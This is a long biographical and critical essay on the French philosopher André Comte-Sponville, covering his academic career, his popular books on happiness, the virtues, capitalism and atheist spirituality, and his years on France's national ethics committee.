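# André Comte-Sponville: from Sorbonne lecturer to public philosopher

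## How did a Sorbonne lecturer become a writer for the general public?

André Comte-Sponville (born in Paris in 1952) is a French philosopher and essayist. He is an atheist and a materialist, meaning he believes everything that exists, including the mind, is matter or a product of it. He taught philosophy in secondary schools for several years and then at the University of Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne. A book on the virtues made him famous in 1995, and he later left the university to write and lecture for the general public. He served on France's national bioethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), from 2008 to 2016. Since 2021 he has run the Institut Diderot, a think tank with links to the insurance group Covéa.

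### Training and first posts

Comte-Sponville had the classic training of a French academic philosopher. He studied at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, a selective state school that trains teachers and researchers. He then passed the agrégation in philosophy, the competitive national examination used to recruit France's most qualified teachers. The lecture agency Speakers Academy's profile, *André Comte-Sponville*, also lists a third-cycle doctorate, a research degree that France abolished in 1984. It was shorter than the *doctorat d'État*, which traditionally led to a professorship.

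At the ENS he met two of the most famous philosophers then teaching in France. The Marxist Louis Althusser became his "great teacher and friend", as Alfredo Barrera Baca put it in *Comte-Sponville* (2018), a speech for the award of an honorary doctorate by the Universidad Autónoma del Estado de México. Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction, put him off. Comte-Sponville leafed through Derrida's *Glas* in a bookshop and didn't buy it because it was unintelligible, thick and expensive. He then worked through Derrida's article on *différance*, pen in hand, and decided that this was no way to do philosophy. He wondered what it could offer the general public if a philosophy student at the ENS had such trouble following it. He told this story to Sébastien Charles in *André Comte-Sponville ou l'art de l'entre-deux* (1998), a long interview held during the Quebec City book fair in September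 1997 and the best first-hand source for this part of his life.

His first job was in a lycée, the upper secondary school where French pupils meet philosophy in their final year. In *Quel est le but de la philosophie ?*, Comte-Sponville (2000) recalled spending several years there. Every September he had to explain this new subject to adolescents who would study it for three, five or eight hours a week, depending on their stream. This teaching remained a model for him. When Charles asked whether popularising a philosopher always distorts him a little, he answered that of course it does, and that so does any lesson on Kant or Hegel in a final-year class.

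He wrote his first book, *Le mythe d'Icare*, between 1979 and 1982, while teaching full time. He defended it as his third-cycle thesis in January 1983, and a year later the Presses universitaires de France (PUF), a leading academic publisher, published it. He wanted colleagues to take it seriously, but he also wanted the "cultivated general public", his usual phrase for well-read non-specialists, to understand it. He recalls that it sold about 5,000 copies in its first year, which astonished PUF because he was unknown.

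The book puzzled academic philosophers because it dealt with Epicurus, Spinoza and the Buddha and almost entirely ignored the French philosophers of the previous twenty years. Sarah Kofman, a philosopher at Paris I, asked his editor who this fellow was, citing Epicurus on every page without a line on Derrida. One of Comte-Sponville's old teachers told him that he was philosophising in a way that no one had for centuries, or dared to any more. Comte-Sponville admitted to Charles that he had feared ridicule far more than argument.

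Comte-Sponville taught temporary courses at Paris I in 1983–84 and joined its staff in 1984, a few months after *Le mythe d'Icare* came out. Paris I is one of the successors of the old University of Paris and shares the historic Sorbonne building, which is why it is called "the Sorbonne" for short. *Le mythe d'Icare* is the first volume of a two-volume work that he remembered writing over eight years while teaching school full-time. By his own dates, that can be true only of the first volume, because the second, *Vivre*, appeared in 1988, after he had joined the university.

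His rank at Paris I was *maître de conférences*, a tenured lecturer one step below professor. PUF gave this rank in the author's note to his *Petit traité des grandes vertus* (1995), the book that made his name. Foreign publishers and booksellers have overstated it. Macmillan's *André Comte-Sponville* calls him "a professor at the Sorbonne", and Hugendubel, a German bookseller, and Penguin's *Andre Comte-Sponville* both call him "Professor of Philosophy" there. The mistake is easy to explain, because in French a *professeur* is anyone who teaches at a lycée or above, and Comte-Sponville used the word for himself in that sense when he talked to Charles.

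### The success of the *Petit traité*

After *Vivre*, he was tired of trying to keep a long book both rigorous and readable, so he began writing separately for academics and general readers. He wrote technical papers for academic conferences, partly because his new post required them, and short, untechnical pieces for magazines. With the *Petit traité*, he returned to writing a long book for a wide readership. It was 392 pages long, cost 149 francs, and had eighteen chapters on the virtues, from politeness to love.

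The book was harder to read than its reputation suggests. Comte-Sponville thought he had written something pleasant and unacademic, but the doctors and company heads who came to his lectures told him he was easier to follow in person than on the page. He reckoned that 95% of the population would find the book difficult. The readers who made it a success were evidently willing to take on a difficult book.

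It is difficult to establish how many readers the *Petit traité* had. Publishers call it a bestseller without giving a number. *El capitalismo inventó el amor*, an interview in the Argentine daily La Nación with Comte-Sponville's friend Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister, reports that Ferry's own introduction to philosophy had sold more than 300,000 copies in France. This gives some idea of the size of the market, but the figure is for a different book, some ten years later, and doesn't show how many copies the *Petit traité* sold.

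The translations are better documented, although the sources disagree. Macmillan counts nineteen languages, Hugendubel counts 24, and Penguin and Penguin Random House's *Andre Comte-Sponville* both count 25. These notices are undated, but the books they mention suggest an order. Macmillan names only the treatise. Hugendubel's figure accompanies *The Little Book of Philosophy*, which came out in English in 2005, and Penguin Random House mentions a book on atheist spirituality whose French original dates from 2006. So the count probably rose during the 2000s, with 25 as the latest figure.

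According to Inventaire's *André Comte-Sponville*, an entry in an open catalogue of books, he also received the Prix La Bruyère, a prize of the Académie française, and the rank of knight in the Légion d'honneur, France's highest order of merit. Both are usually dated to 1996, which would fit a book published in 1995, but the entry gives no year for either.

The success mainly increased the demand for him in person. He received many more invitations to appear on television, and told Charles that he turned down four or five for each one he accepted. Strangers recognised him in the street, which he disliked; he said his fantasy was that everyone would read him and nobody would recognise him. So many readers wrote asking to meet him that he had a standard reply, asking to keep the little solitude he had left. Some correspondents took him for a sage or wanted a guru. He published *Impromptus*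 (1996), a collection of short personal essays, partly to show them that he was an anxious man who did not find happiness easy.

Journalists kept asking Comte-Sponville why philosophy was selling, and he came to attribute it to three declines and an economic crisis. He argued that people had stopped believing the ready-made answers about how to live that the churches, Marxism and the human sciences had each seemed to supply. (In the third case he blamed the public's expectations, since psychoanalysis and sociology had never aimed to make anyone happy.) Consumption was also no longer rising as it had after the war, so people looked for happiness elsewhere. These causes explain fairly well why the French might want philosophy, but they poorly explain why they wanted it in 1995, when religious practice had been falling and unemployment rising for two decades. Comte-Sponville partly conceded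 this by adding another cause, the effort of a generation of philosophers, including himself and Ferry, to write clearly again. He thought his first book had been ten years ahead of its time.

### His defence of writing for non-specialists

Charles interviewed Comte-Sponville for a journal issue on the popularisation of philosophy and pressed him on whether his own work was popularisation. Comte-Sponville gave a two-part answer, and admitted at the outset that the parts do not obviously fit together.

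First, he thought that philosophy is in principle for everyone. In practice it requires some command of language and logic and a general education, so its real audience is the educated general public. He saw no reason why an architect, a doctor or a mathematics teacher couldn't understand the philosophers of their own time. Spinoza corresponded with grain brokers, and Descartes wrote the *Discourse on Method* in French so that people without Latin could read it.

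Second, strictly speaking, nobody can popularise philosophy. To popularise is to pass on the results of a body of knowledge without the proofs and experiments that established them. Readers of Hubert Reeves's book on cosmic evolution, *Patience dans l'azur*, learn what astronomers have found without being able to redo the calculations. Popularising therefore requires established results and a method of proof, and philosophy has neither. Its arguments don't settle questions as proofs do, and it reflects on what people know without adding to it. Comte-Sponville thinks that God does not exist, for example, but he doesn't know it, so he has no finding to simplify.

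He made an exception for the history of philosophy, which can be popularised because what Descartes or Epicurus thought about God is a matter of knowledge. He was happy to call that part of his own work popularisation. His example was Jostein Gaarder's novel *Sophie's World*, which teaches readers a good deal about past philosophers but very little about what Gaarder thinks. Increasingly, though, he took Montaigne's *Essays* and Pascal's *Pensées* as his models. Anyone can read these books, but they are not popularisations, because they don't water down an earlier, more technical doctrine.

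The argument shows that a plainly written book of philosophy need not be a diluted version of a harder one. But it depends on a narrow definition, because a popular book can leave out objections, distinctions and steps of an argument as well as proofs. Their absence can matter to a reader whether or not the full argument would have amounted to a proof. Comte-Sponville accepted this when he said that some problems require technicality. Readers had told him that they bought Spinoza's *Ethics* because of his books and understood none of it.

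He then turned to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher to whom he felt closest on this question. Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* is extremely difficult and, in Hume's own phrase, "fell dead-born from the press." Hume went on to write the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* and the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, which an educated person can read without preparation. Comte-Sponville admired him for not ranking abstruse philosophy above popular philosophy. He also claimed that his own academic work informed his popular books, and that writing for the public forced him back to the questions that matter, whereas pure specialists might spend hundreds of pages on a problem with hardly any philosophical stakes.

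Hume's example supports the claim that one author can do both, but it counts against the claim that philosophy cannot be popularised. His *Enquiry* largely restates the first book of the *Treatise* in an easier form, which is popularisation or something very close to it.

### The academic objection

The best-known critic of intellectuals on television was the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose *Sur la télévision* appeared in 1996. Bourdieu called such intellectuals "fast thinkers", and Comte-Sponville assumed this included him, though he noted that the book hardly mentioned him. He summarised the charge to Charles as the claim that media intellectuals write books only to get on television. He thought the writers he knew did the opposite. Books were the main work of their lives, and they went on television so that people would read them.

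That may well be true, but it only answers a charge about motives. A writer who cares only about books can still owe his standing to producers and booksellers who, like most of his readers, cannot check his reading of Spinoza. I think the more serious worry about popular philosophy, and the one worth raising against any successful author, is that the public can reward a book without being able to correct its mistakes.

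Comte-Sponville's views on clarity partly answer this. He told Charles that obscurity protects an author because nobody can refute what they cannot follow. He made the same point in his *Dictionnaire philosophique* (2001), where he wrote that to be obscure is to lack politeness towards one's readers or courage towards one's opponents. Louis Cornellier (2005), an admirer, quoted the entry in *André Comte-Sponville*, a review in the Quebec magazine *Spirale*. He contrasted it with the view of the philosopher Michel Morin, who had attacked the "philistines" who want everything to be clear at once. Morin argued that thinkers often discover a thought only while expressing it, and so cannot be clear about it beforehand. Cornellier replied that such half-formed thoughts might be better left unpublished. Even so, clarity only makes correction possible, since someone competent still has to read the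 book and object.

By Comte-Sponville's account, few of his colleagues read him carefully. Those who disliked his work, he said, often knew only the *Petit traité*, which they had read hastily, and were surprised when he sent them his more technical writing. He accepted some of the blame, since most of that writing had appeared in conference proceedings and in journals with very few readers. One example is *"Je ne suis pas philosophe". Montaigne et la philosophie* (1994), a thirteen-page article in the bulletin of a society of Montaigne scholars.

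This is a convincing defence of his competence but a weaker defence of the *Petit traité*, because a critic who has read only that book may still be right about it. The defence is also limited because much of the specialist work is history of philosophy, which Comte-Sponville ranked below philosophy proper, as its servant. He pointed to the opening articles of *Valeur et vérité* (1994) for technical philosophy of his own, and a fair-minded critic would have to start with them.

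Ferry was blunter when La Nación asked him about the charge that he, Comte-Sponville and Michel Onfray, another bestselling philosopher, had reduced philosophy to "how to live well in ten lessons". He blamed jealousy and good sales, but guessing at the critics' motives is as weak an argument as guessing at the writers' motives. He also pointed out that he and Comte-Sponville were career academics who had merely escaped the tyranny of the footnote.

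### Leaving Paris I

Secondary accounts usually date Comte-Sponville's departure from the university to 1998, but a first-hand statement of his reasons is harder to find. In September 1997 he was still a working lecturer when he spoke to Charles, and he gave no hint that he meant to resign. He said that over ten or fifteen years he had been moving away from the "university ghetto" and towards Montaigne and Pascal, and that academic conferences bored him atrociously. He had also written a bestseller, so he could presumably afford to leave. These are plausible reasons for his decision, but they are inferences.

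Publishers' notices make the date even less clear. Herder's *André Comte-Sponville* mentions his appointment to the ethics committee in March 2008 but describes him as still teaching at the Sorbonne, while Penguin Random House describes his time there as past. The most likely explanation is that Herder reused an old biography.

He had also told Charles that he intended to keep writing for specialists, and he did. Cairn.info's *André Comte-Sponville*, a page on a French-language journal platform, lists a 2015 study of the moralist La Rochefoucauld in *Dix-septième siècle* among his articles. In 2022 he wrote in the *Revue philosophique* about Marcel Conche, the Montaigne scholar whose work he had championed for much of his career.

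## What do his main books argue?

Comte-Sponville's materialism rests on a distinction between what comes first as a cause and what comes first in value. Matter comes first as a cause, since without brains there would be no thought, justice or love. But thought and love are worth more to us than the matter that produces them. A materialist can therefore care about them as much as a believer does, and only has to give up the belief that something outside nature guarantees them. From 1984 on, Comte-Sponville worked out what this means for happiness, then for morality, business and religion.

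### Happiness without hope

*Le mythe d'Icare* and *Vivre* make up the *Traité du désespoir et de la béatitude* (1984–1988). Comte-Sponville called its main parts labyrinths: the self, politics and art in the first volume, and morality and meaning in the second. The first volume's title refers to Icarus, who escaped from a labyrinth by flying.

Comte-Sponville begins the book by arguing that people who said they were living in an age of despair, with the churches and the ideologies in decline, were merely disappointed. He thought that only someone who still hopes can be disappointed. In *A ética materialista e a sabedoria do desespero em Sponville*, the Brazilian philosopher Oliveira (2014) describes the cycle Comte-Sponville had in mind. Each new hope makes the failure of the previous one bearable and then fails too, so that, in Pascal's phrase, we never live but only hope to live. Following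 the Roman Epicurean poet Lucretius, Comte-Sponville took the rock in the myth of Sisyphus, which always rolls back down, to stand for hope and fear.

His central argument comes from Spinoza. Hope and fear go together, because both concern something uncertain, and whoever hopes for a good result fears a bad one. Wisdom is serenity, or the absence of fear, so a wise person has no hopes either and is literally in despair, since *désespoir* is the lack of *espoir*. Comte-Sponville identified this despair with what Spinoza called beatitude and treated it as the soul's health, whereas Kierkegaard had treated despair as a sickness of the soul.

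If hope and fear are inseparable, then the wise don't hope, but it doesn't follow that people who lose hope become wise. Most of them are plainly miserable. Comte-Sponville needed a further argument, which he gave most clearly in a later lecture, *Le bonheur, désespérément* (2000). To hope, he said, is to desire something without enjoying it, without knowing whether it will happen and without being able to bring it about. The opposites of these three lacks are pleasure in what we have, knowledge of what is true, and action on what depends on us. Someone who stopped hoping would still have all three. BookBeat's *Le bonheur désespérément*, a retailer's notice, quotes the Woody Allen joke he used to make the point: how happy I would be if I were happy!

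This also answers the worry that people without hope would do nothing. On his definition, someone who sets out to build a house wants to build it and starts digging, rather than hoping. The definition is less help to a parent whose child is seriously ill. The parent doesn't know the outcome and can't control it, and thinking clearly won't turn the wish for a recovery into an action. Comte-Sponville could only recommend acceptance, and he didn't pretend it was easy. He held that we will be happy only in proportion to the despair we are able to go through.

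"Gay despair" (*gai désespoir*) is the name for this condition once it no longer involves grief. "Gay" has its older sense of cheerful, as in Nietzsche's *Gay Science*. Charles lists a 1984 review by the critic Robert Maggiori with the phrase in its title, and Comte-Sponville later used it as the title of a short book. For Comte-Sponville, nobody ever stops desiring, and a person can only come to desire what is there instead of what is missing. Gay despair is therefore not indifference, and Oliveira goes too far when he writes that the sage is happy because he no longer desires.

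A Stoic who believed in providence could accept most of this, but materialism also removes the largest hope, eternal life, and with it the largest fear, hell. That was Epicurus's aim, and Marcel Conche had already returned to the Greeks for this kind of wisdom. Comte-Sponville openly called materialism a tragic way of thinking, because the things that have most value, life and the mind, will die.

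In 1997, Charles objected to Comte-Sponville that philosophy itself had perhaps become a new hope, and the most dangerous one because it was the most seductive. Comte-Sponville agreed, and said this was the theme of the conclusion of *Vivre*, which he complained that critics generally hadn't reached. In his view, to hope for wisdom is to misunderstand it. He liked to quote the Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna, who said that anyone who still distinguishes nirvana from ordinary life is still in ordinary life.

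The same worry helps explain why his allegiances changed. When he began to write, Spinoza was by far his main reference, with Epicurus some way behind. He came to Montaigne later, and it took him years because he found the language of the *Essays* difficult. By 1997 he sided with Montaigne against Spinoza on dogmatism, because he thought Spinoza had deceived himself about what his geometrical demonstrations could prove. He kept Spinoza's idea of happiness but gave up the claim to have demonstrated it.

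### From politeness to love

If nothing outside nature guarantees morality, it must have grown out of something that was not yet moral. The *Petit traité des grandes vertus* (1995) is largely about how that happened. Comte-Sponville wrote in a summary of the book that there is no Good in itself. Good doesn't exist until somebody does it, and the virtues are our values put into practice. The book covers eighteen virtues in this order: politeness, fidelity, prudence, temperance, courage, justice, generosity, compassion, mercy, gratitude, humility, simplicity, tolerance, purity, gentleness, good faith, humour and love. Politeness comes before the four cardinal virtues of the ancients (prudence, temperance, courage and justice).

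Comte-Sponville knew that politeness was an odd place to start. *Politeness*, the English version of the opening chapter, begins by warning readers not to be taken in by good manners (Comte-Sponville, 2001). A polite torturer is still a torturer, and his manners make the horror worse, as white gloves make blood more visible. Comte-Sponville argues that politeness isn't a virtue. It comes first because the virtues must grow from something else, and if that were also a virtue, it would need an origin too.

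His evidence is the upbringing of children. A small child is told "don't say bad words", "don't interrupt", "don't steal" and "don't lie" in the same tone and given the same reason, that it isn't nice. The child cannot yet tell bad manners from wrongdoing. It learns what people do before what they ought to do, and only gradually separates the two.

Comte-Sponville also uses this idea to solve a puzzle in Aristotle, who held that we become just by doing just acts. The puzzle is how someone who is not yet just can do them. Habit can't explain this, since a habit presupposes that we have already begun. He preferred Kant's answer, which is discipline imposed from outside. A child who says "thank you" or "please" is pretending to be grateful or respectful, and after enough pretending, the gratitude and respect become real.

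He wrote that politeness leads to morality "or can lead" to it. Manners don't guarantee morality, since a polite torturer also said "thank you" as a child. It is doubtful that they are even necessary, because small children comfort each other before they have any manners. He thought that an upbringing also needs love, and in the last chapter he put love at the beginning too.

In *L'amour*, Comte-Sponville starts that chapter by asking why love belongs in a treatise on virtues, since nobody can love on command and love therefore cannot be a duty. He replies that duty constrains us, while virtue is a kind of freedom. No mother feeds her child out of duty, and he can think of no more dreadful phrase than "conjugal duty". He argues that we need morality only where love is lacking, which is nearly everywhere. His maxim for those cases is to act as if you loved, which means doing what you would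 have done anyway out of love.

Comte-Sponville thought that morality, like politeness, involves pretence. To be polite is to act as if one were virtuous, and to be moral is to act as if one loved. Someone who does love no longer has to pretend, which is how he understood the old Christian saying "Love, and do what you will". He found Kant's account of morality rather comical, since a man ready to lie, kill and torture will hardly stop because he cannot make his maxim a universal law without contradiction. If we do care about the contradiction, he thought, it is because somebody once loved us and we have kept some of that love.

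For Comte-Sponville, politeness is the first of the virtues, but the love between mother and infant comes before it. He admitted that this is circular but denied that the circle is vicious, since the love a baby receives differs from the love an adult becomes capable of. That seems right, but it weakens the opening chapter, because if being loved is what makes morality possible, politeness may only give morality a shape.

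He went on to discuss three traditional kinds of love. He found the first in Plato's *Symposium*, where guests at a dinner make speeches about love. In Aristophanes' well-known speech, Zeus cuts double human beings in half, and each half searches for the other. Comte-Sponville said that this is love as we dream of it. He gave reports of couples who had really found such fusion the same weight as reports from people who had seen the Virgin Mary. He thought Socrates was closer to the truth when he said that love (*eros*) is desire, and desire is lack.

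But happy couples exist, and they couldn't if love were only lack, because it would end as soon as we got what we wanted. So he turned to a second kind, *philia*, Aristotle's word for friendship, which he combined with Spinoza's definition of love as a joy that has a cause outside us. To love in this sense is to be glad that someone exists. Moving from *eros* to *philia* is like moving from hope to gay despair, since in both cases we pass from wanting what is absent to enjoying what is present. He called the third kind *agape*, the New Testament's word for a love that asks for nothing and extends to strangers and enemies. He was not sure anyone has ever achieved it, but he kept it as an ideal.

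### The four orders

*Le capitalisme est-il moral ?* (2004) argues that a company or a laboratory cannot be run on love, even if love is the highest virtue. The book grew out of lectures, many of them for business audiences who had been hearing that ethics pays, a slogan Comte-Sponville distrusted. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because it keeps his customers. He acts as duty requires, but out of interest, so his honesty has no moral worth. If ethics pays, a firm that adopts it for that reason is simply managing itself well.

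Comte-Sponville went back to Pascal to explain what had gone wrong. Pascal had separated the orders of the body, the mind and charity. He called it ridiculous to confuse them, and called it tyranny to demand through one what only another can give, as when a strong man thinks his strength entitles him to love. Comte-Sponville replaced Pascal's orders with four of his own.

| Order | The question people ask in it | What limits or completes it |
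|---|---|---|
| Techno-scientific (including the economy) | Is it possible? Is it true? | Law and politics |
| Legal and political | Is it legal? | Morality |
| Moral | Is it right or wrong? | Love |
| Ethical (the order of love) | Does it bring joy or sadness? | For an atheist, nothing |

Comte-Sponville's examples include human reproductive cloning and changes to the genes that people pass on to their children. A biologist can find out whether these are possible, but biology can't settle whether anyone should do them, because no experiment bears on that question. He also thought that if science and technology are left to themselves, people will end up doing whatever is possible, provided there is a market for it. The limit must therefore come from outside, for example from a parliament that bans the procedure.

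The law has the same weakness, though. A parliament that can ban cloning can also permit it, and a majority can pass racist laws by correct procedure. A constitution may forbid such laws, but the people can amend it. A man can also obey every law in force while being selfish, contemptuous and full of hatred, and Comte-Sponville called him a law-abiding bastard. Citizens therefore need something other than law to determine what they must refuse to do, even when they have the right or the votes to do it.

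Morality is different. Nobody needs protecting from people who are too good, so he said that love completes morality without limiting it. A person who did only his duty would be a Pharisee. He saw no need to limit love either, since too much of it is hardly a threat to us.

The claim about technology looks too strong as a prediction. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, though no law required it. Comte-Sponville could say that they acted as responsible human beings and that nothing in the science itself required them to stop. That is a good reply, but it makes the claim nearly true by definition, because whatever restrains scientists then counts as law or morality. The claim still makes the useful point that technical competence doesn't settle how it should be used.

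He named the two ways of confusing the orders. "Barbarism" is subjecting a higher order to a lower one. Technocrats do this when they let experts or markets decide what voters should decide, and he accused Lenin and Trotsky of it for judging morality by its usefulness to the revolution. "Angelism" is the opposite mistake, trying to abolish the constraints of a lower order in the name of a higher one. People make this mistake when they expect generosity to end mass poverty, which requires economic growth and a social policy, and governments do when they think willpower can end unemployment.

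*Le capitalisme est-il moral ?* (*Is Capitalism Moral?*) argues that capitalism belongs to the same order as science and technology, so it is amoral, like the weather. Comte-Sponville calls it angelism to ask capitalism to be virtuous. Companies have accounts, interests and customers but no morals, he argues, so the people inside them must have some. Adapting an idea from the philosopher Simone Weil, he adds that groups tend to sink towards the lower orders as if by gravity, and that only individuals climb.

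It is hard to find a serious published critique of the four orders that Comte-Sponville answered. Cairn.info lists a 2011 piece by him called "Responses" in the *Revue internationale de philosophie*, so he did reply to academic readers on some of his work. The most natural objection is that the orders are not really separate. Markets consist partly of law, since trade requires property and contracts, and science depends on researchers who don't lie about their data, whereas the weather depends on neither law nor morality. In the book, Comte-Sponville allowed for some of this by saying that everyone lives in all four orders at once and that the point is to distinguish them. But if law and morality are already part of the economy, then people chose their particular form of capitalism, including its rules about property and wages, and can judge it, which is harder to see when the whole system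 is called amoral.

The scheme also gives no rule for cases where the orders conflict, as when a manager can save a firm only by dismissing people who have done nothing wrong. Comte-Sponville saw this as a merit, because he thought no expert could make the decision for the manager. He used "responsibility" to mean making such decisions oneself.

### Spirituality without God

The table leaves a space above love, where a believer would put God. In *L'esprit de l'athéisme* (2006), translated as *The Little Book of Atheist Spirituality*, Comte-Sponville explains why he leaves it empty. The novelist Nancy Huston urged him to write the book after hearing him lecture on the subject. In *Ateisten om Gud*, the theologian Orylski, who studies French atheism as a constructive view of life, writes that it became enormously popular in France. The book has three chapters, on whether we can do without religion,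 whether God exists, and whether atheists can have a spirituality.

He answered the first question by saying that individuals can do without religion, but no society can do without what religion used to supply. Washington Examiner's *An Unbeliever's Prayer*, a hostile review, quotes his list of what that was: communion, fidelity and love. By communion he meant sharing something without dividing it. Friends who share a cake each get a smaller piece, but they enjoy it more because they eat it together. By fidelity he meant the attachment to a religious tradition's values that remains after one loses faith. According to Dubious Disciple's *Book review*, he thinks our morals provide the basis of religion, rather than the other way round.

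He had six reasons for being an atheist. Three were reasons not to believe in God, and the first of these was the weakness of the traditional proofs. *The Book of Atheist Spirituality*, a short notice in The Independent, quotes his question about the ontological argument, which derives God's existence from the idea of a perfect being: "How could a definition possibly prove an existence?" He gave more weight to the argument that the universe needs a cause because it might not have existed, but he saw no reason why that cause should be a person. It could simply be nature, as Spinoza thought.

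He also pointed out that he had no experience of God, and argued that a God who wanted us to know him could surely make himself plainer. Believers reply that God hides in order to leave us free. Comte-Sponville answered that ignorance has never made anyone free, and that on this theory we would be freer than God, since God presumably knows that he exists. The remaining negative reason is that God explains nothing, because we understand God even less than the universe he is supposed to explain.

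The other three arguments are reasons to believe that there is no God. There is too much evil in the world, human beings are too mediocre to be the work of a perfect creator, and God is too close to what we most want. We want to be loved, to see justice done and not to die, and religion promises all of this. That should make us suspicious, but it proves little, since a belief can be both welcome and true. The argument from evil is much stronger. The Washington Examiner's reviewer found all six arguments over-familiar, which is fair, although Comte-Sponville never presented them as new.

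He did not think they amounted to proof. He described himself as a "non-dogmatic and faithful" atheist. A dogmatic atheist claims to *know* there is no God, whereas Comte-Sponville, as he had told Charles, only thought so. He made the same point in Avvenire, an Italian Catholic daily, in an article discussed in the blog post *Comte-Sponville: non-dogmatic, faithful, atheist mysticism*. The word "faithful" distinguishes him from atheists who want to discard the Christian inheritance along with the creed.

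A fellow unbeliever objected to Comte-Sponville's fidelity to religious tradition. Secular Frontier's *The Little Book of Atheist Spirituality* (2008), a blog review, welcomed it as a corrective to atheists who are merely hostile to religion, but added that it wouldn't satisfy those who value the Enlightenment because it promised a break with such traditions. A direct answer from Comte-Sponville is hard to find, but his books suggest one. The Enlightenment's own values were also inherited, and people who reject the whole inheritance may have nothing left to oppose to fanatics. I find this only half convincing. The tradition handed down the Inquisition as well as the Sermon on the Mount, and fidelity alone gives us no way to choose between them. He had admitted as much in the *Petit traité*, where he denied that fidelity to something stupid or hateful is a virtue. So we have to choose by reason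 or compassion, and the reviewer could fairly reply that this was the Enlightenment's point.

The last chapter surprised people more. He distinguished spirituality from religion and held that, in a sentence quoted by the bookseller Lavoisier, we could give up spirituality only by amputating part of our humanity. By spirituality he meant the relation of a finite being to the infinite and the eternal, with nature in the place of God. Hermitary's *Comte-Sponville's spirituality* calls the result a strong defence of mysticism. He based his view partly on an experience he had at about twenty-five, in his first teaching post. He was walking in a forest at night with friends when his inner commentary stopped, and he briefly felt that everything was there and nothing was missing. He felt no hope, no fear, and no separation between himself and the rest of the world.

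The Independent's reviewer found his account of this experience in the forest as trite as any religious text, and such states are hard to describe well. A believer might also say that the experience was of God and that Comte-Sponville didn't recognise him. It mattered to Comte-Sponville because it showed that a materialist can have such an experience, and because it briefly gave him the happiness without hope that he soon afterwards began to defend in *Le mythe d'Icare*. He didn't claim that it proved anything about the universe.

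## What did he do on the national ethics committee?

Comte-Sponville joined the CCNE in March 2008 and served for eight years, the longest time the rules normally allowed. The committee meets behind closed doors, so little is known of what he said there. He signed a minority text in favour of legalising assisted dying. He had no known part in drafting the committee's opinion on enhancing healthy brains, although that subject is closer to what he has written about since.

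### The committee and his seat on it

The French government set up the CCNE in 1983, largely because of new techniques of assisted reproduction. Under a 2004 law, it gives opinions on ethical problems raised by advances in biology, medicine and health. The President of the Republic, ministers, the heads of the two chambers of parliament, universities and certain other bodies can refer questions to it, and it can also take up questions itself.

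When Comte-Sponville joined, the committee had a president and 39 members. The President of the Republic chose five of them from the country's "main philosophical and spiritual families". Bodies such as the Academy of Sciences and the Collège de France chose another fifteen from research. The other nineteen were "qualified" people with a competence and interest in ethics. They had to include a deputy, a senator, a member of the Conseil d'État (the highest administrative court) and a judge of the Cour de cassation (the highest civil and criminal court). Government ministers named the remaining fifteen.

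Under these rules, a minister must have named Comte-Sponville to the committee, although Herder and others say President Nicolas Sarkozy appointed him. The CCNE's annual report for 2008 (CCNE, 2009) lists five other people in the President's seats, among them a rabbi and a Catholic moral theologian. It places Comte-Sponville among the nineteen qualified members, as a writer, philosopher and former lecturer at the Sorbonne. Only a minister could have named him to one of those seats, because he was not a member of parliament or a judge, but the list doesn't show which minister did. He therefore did not sit on the committee as a representative of atheism. Herder dates the appointment to 4 March 2008, which is plausible because the committee's new president took office in February 2008 and some members were appointed later.

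Comte-Sponville almost certainly left the committee in April 2016. Members served four-year terms, renewable once, and half the seats came up for renewal every two years. Two terms from March 2008 would end in the spring of 2016, and Le Quotidien du Médecin (2016), a newspaper for doctors, reported that half the members' terms had ended that April. An order of 27 September named new members. The CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2012-2016* confirms that his term ended before 1 January 2017.

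The work was unpaid. Small working groups heard experts and wrote drafts, and the full committee met once a month to discuss and adopt them, usually by consensus. The committee's opinions have no legal force. Jean Claude Ameisen, its president from 2012 to 2016, thought it should make recommendations when a problem was urgent or when someone's basic rights were plainly at stake. Otherwise he wanted it to set out the options and leave the choice to citizens and legislators.

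The committee's opinions could still carry political weight. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 39572*, from October 2013, the deputy Sylvain Berrios complained that President François Hollande had promised to follow the committee's advice but then upset its balance with his appointments. Berrios objected that these left no clergy on the committee. The government replied that the law required members from the main spiritual families but did not require them to be clergy.

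Comte-Sponville, a former lycée teacher, made at least one public appearance for the committee. The CCNE's *Éthique et recherche biomédicale* (2010) lists him as one of three moderators of a session with school pupils on 25 November 2009, part of its annual ethics conference. Eight groups of pupils gave talks on subjects such as embryo research, disability and a patient who refused a transplant. That same morning, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier spoke on "biotechnically modifiable" man, a theme Comte-Sponville later took up.

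### Opinion 121 and assisted dying

In December 2012 Hollande asked the committee three questions about the end of life. The first was how doctors should apply advance directives, the instructions people write in case they can no longer speak for themselves. The second was how to make the last moments more dignified for patients who had stopped treatment. The third was under what strict conditions a conscious patient with a serious and incurable illness could get help to end their own life.

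The Leonetti law of 2005, then in force, let patients refuse treatment but did not let doctors deliberately cause death. The committee adopted Opinion 121 on 13 June 2013, and its members were unanimous on much of it. They wanted palliative care to be available to everyone, including at home. If a patient had written advance directives with a doctor after being diagnosed with a serious illness, they thought those directives should bind doctors, barring exceptions justified in writing. They also supported a right to deep sedation until death for dying patients who had asked to stop treatment.

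The committee's members could not agree on assisted suicide and euthanasia. The majority recommended keeping the ban because they considered the distinction between letting someone die and making someone die essential, though they admitted it is sometimes blurred. They worried that countries which had legalised these practices were extending them to more kinds of patient. They also feared that if doctors could help people die, vulnerable patients who wanted to live might no longer trust medicine to look after them.

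The minority replied that the law had already abolished the distinction. Patients could ask a doctor to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, or even food and water, so the minority argued that doctors were already helping some people to end their lives. In its view, defenders of the ban therefore had to explain why the law allowed some of these requests and not others.

That is a strong argument against treating the distinction as obvious. The distinction could still be useful, since a rule can protect people even if it is unclear exactly which cases it covers, and the majority had defended it partly on those grounds. Someone could also conclude from the argument that the existing law was already too permissive.

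Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fin de vie* (2013) lists Comte-Sponville among the eight members who supported the minority position. It attributes the two dissenting contributions to the geneticist Patrick Gaudray and the lawyer Michel Roux, so Comte-Sponville probably did not write them.

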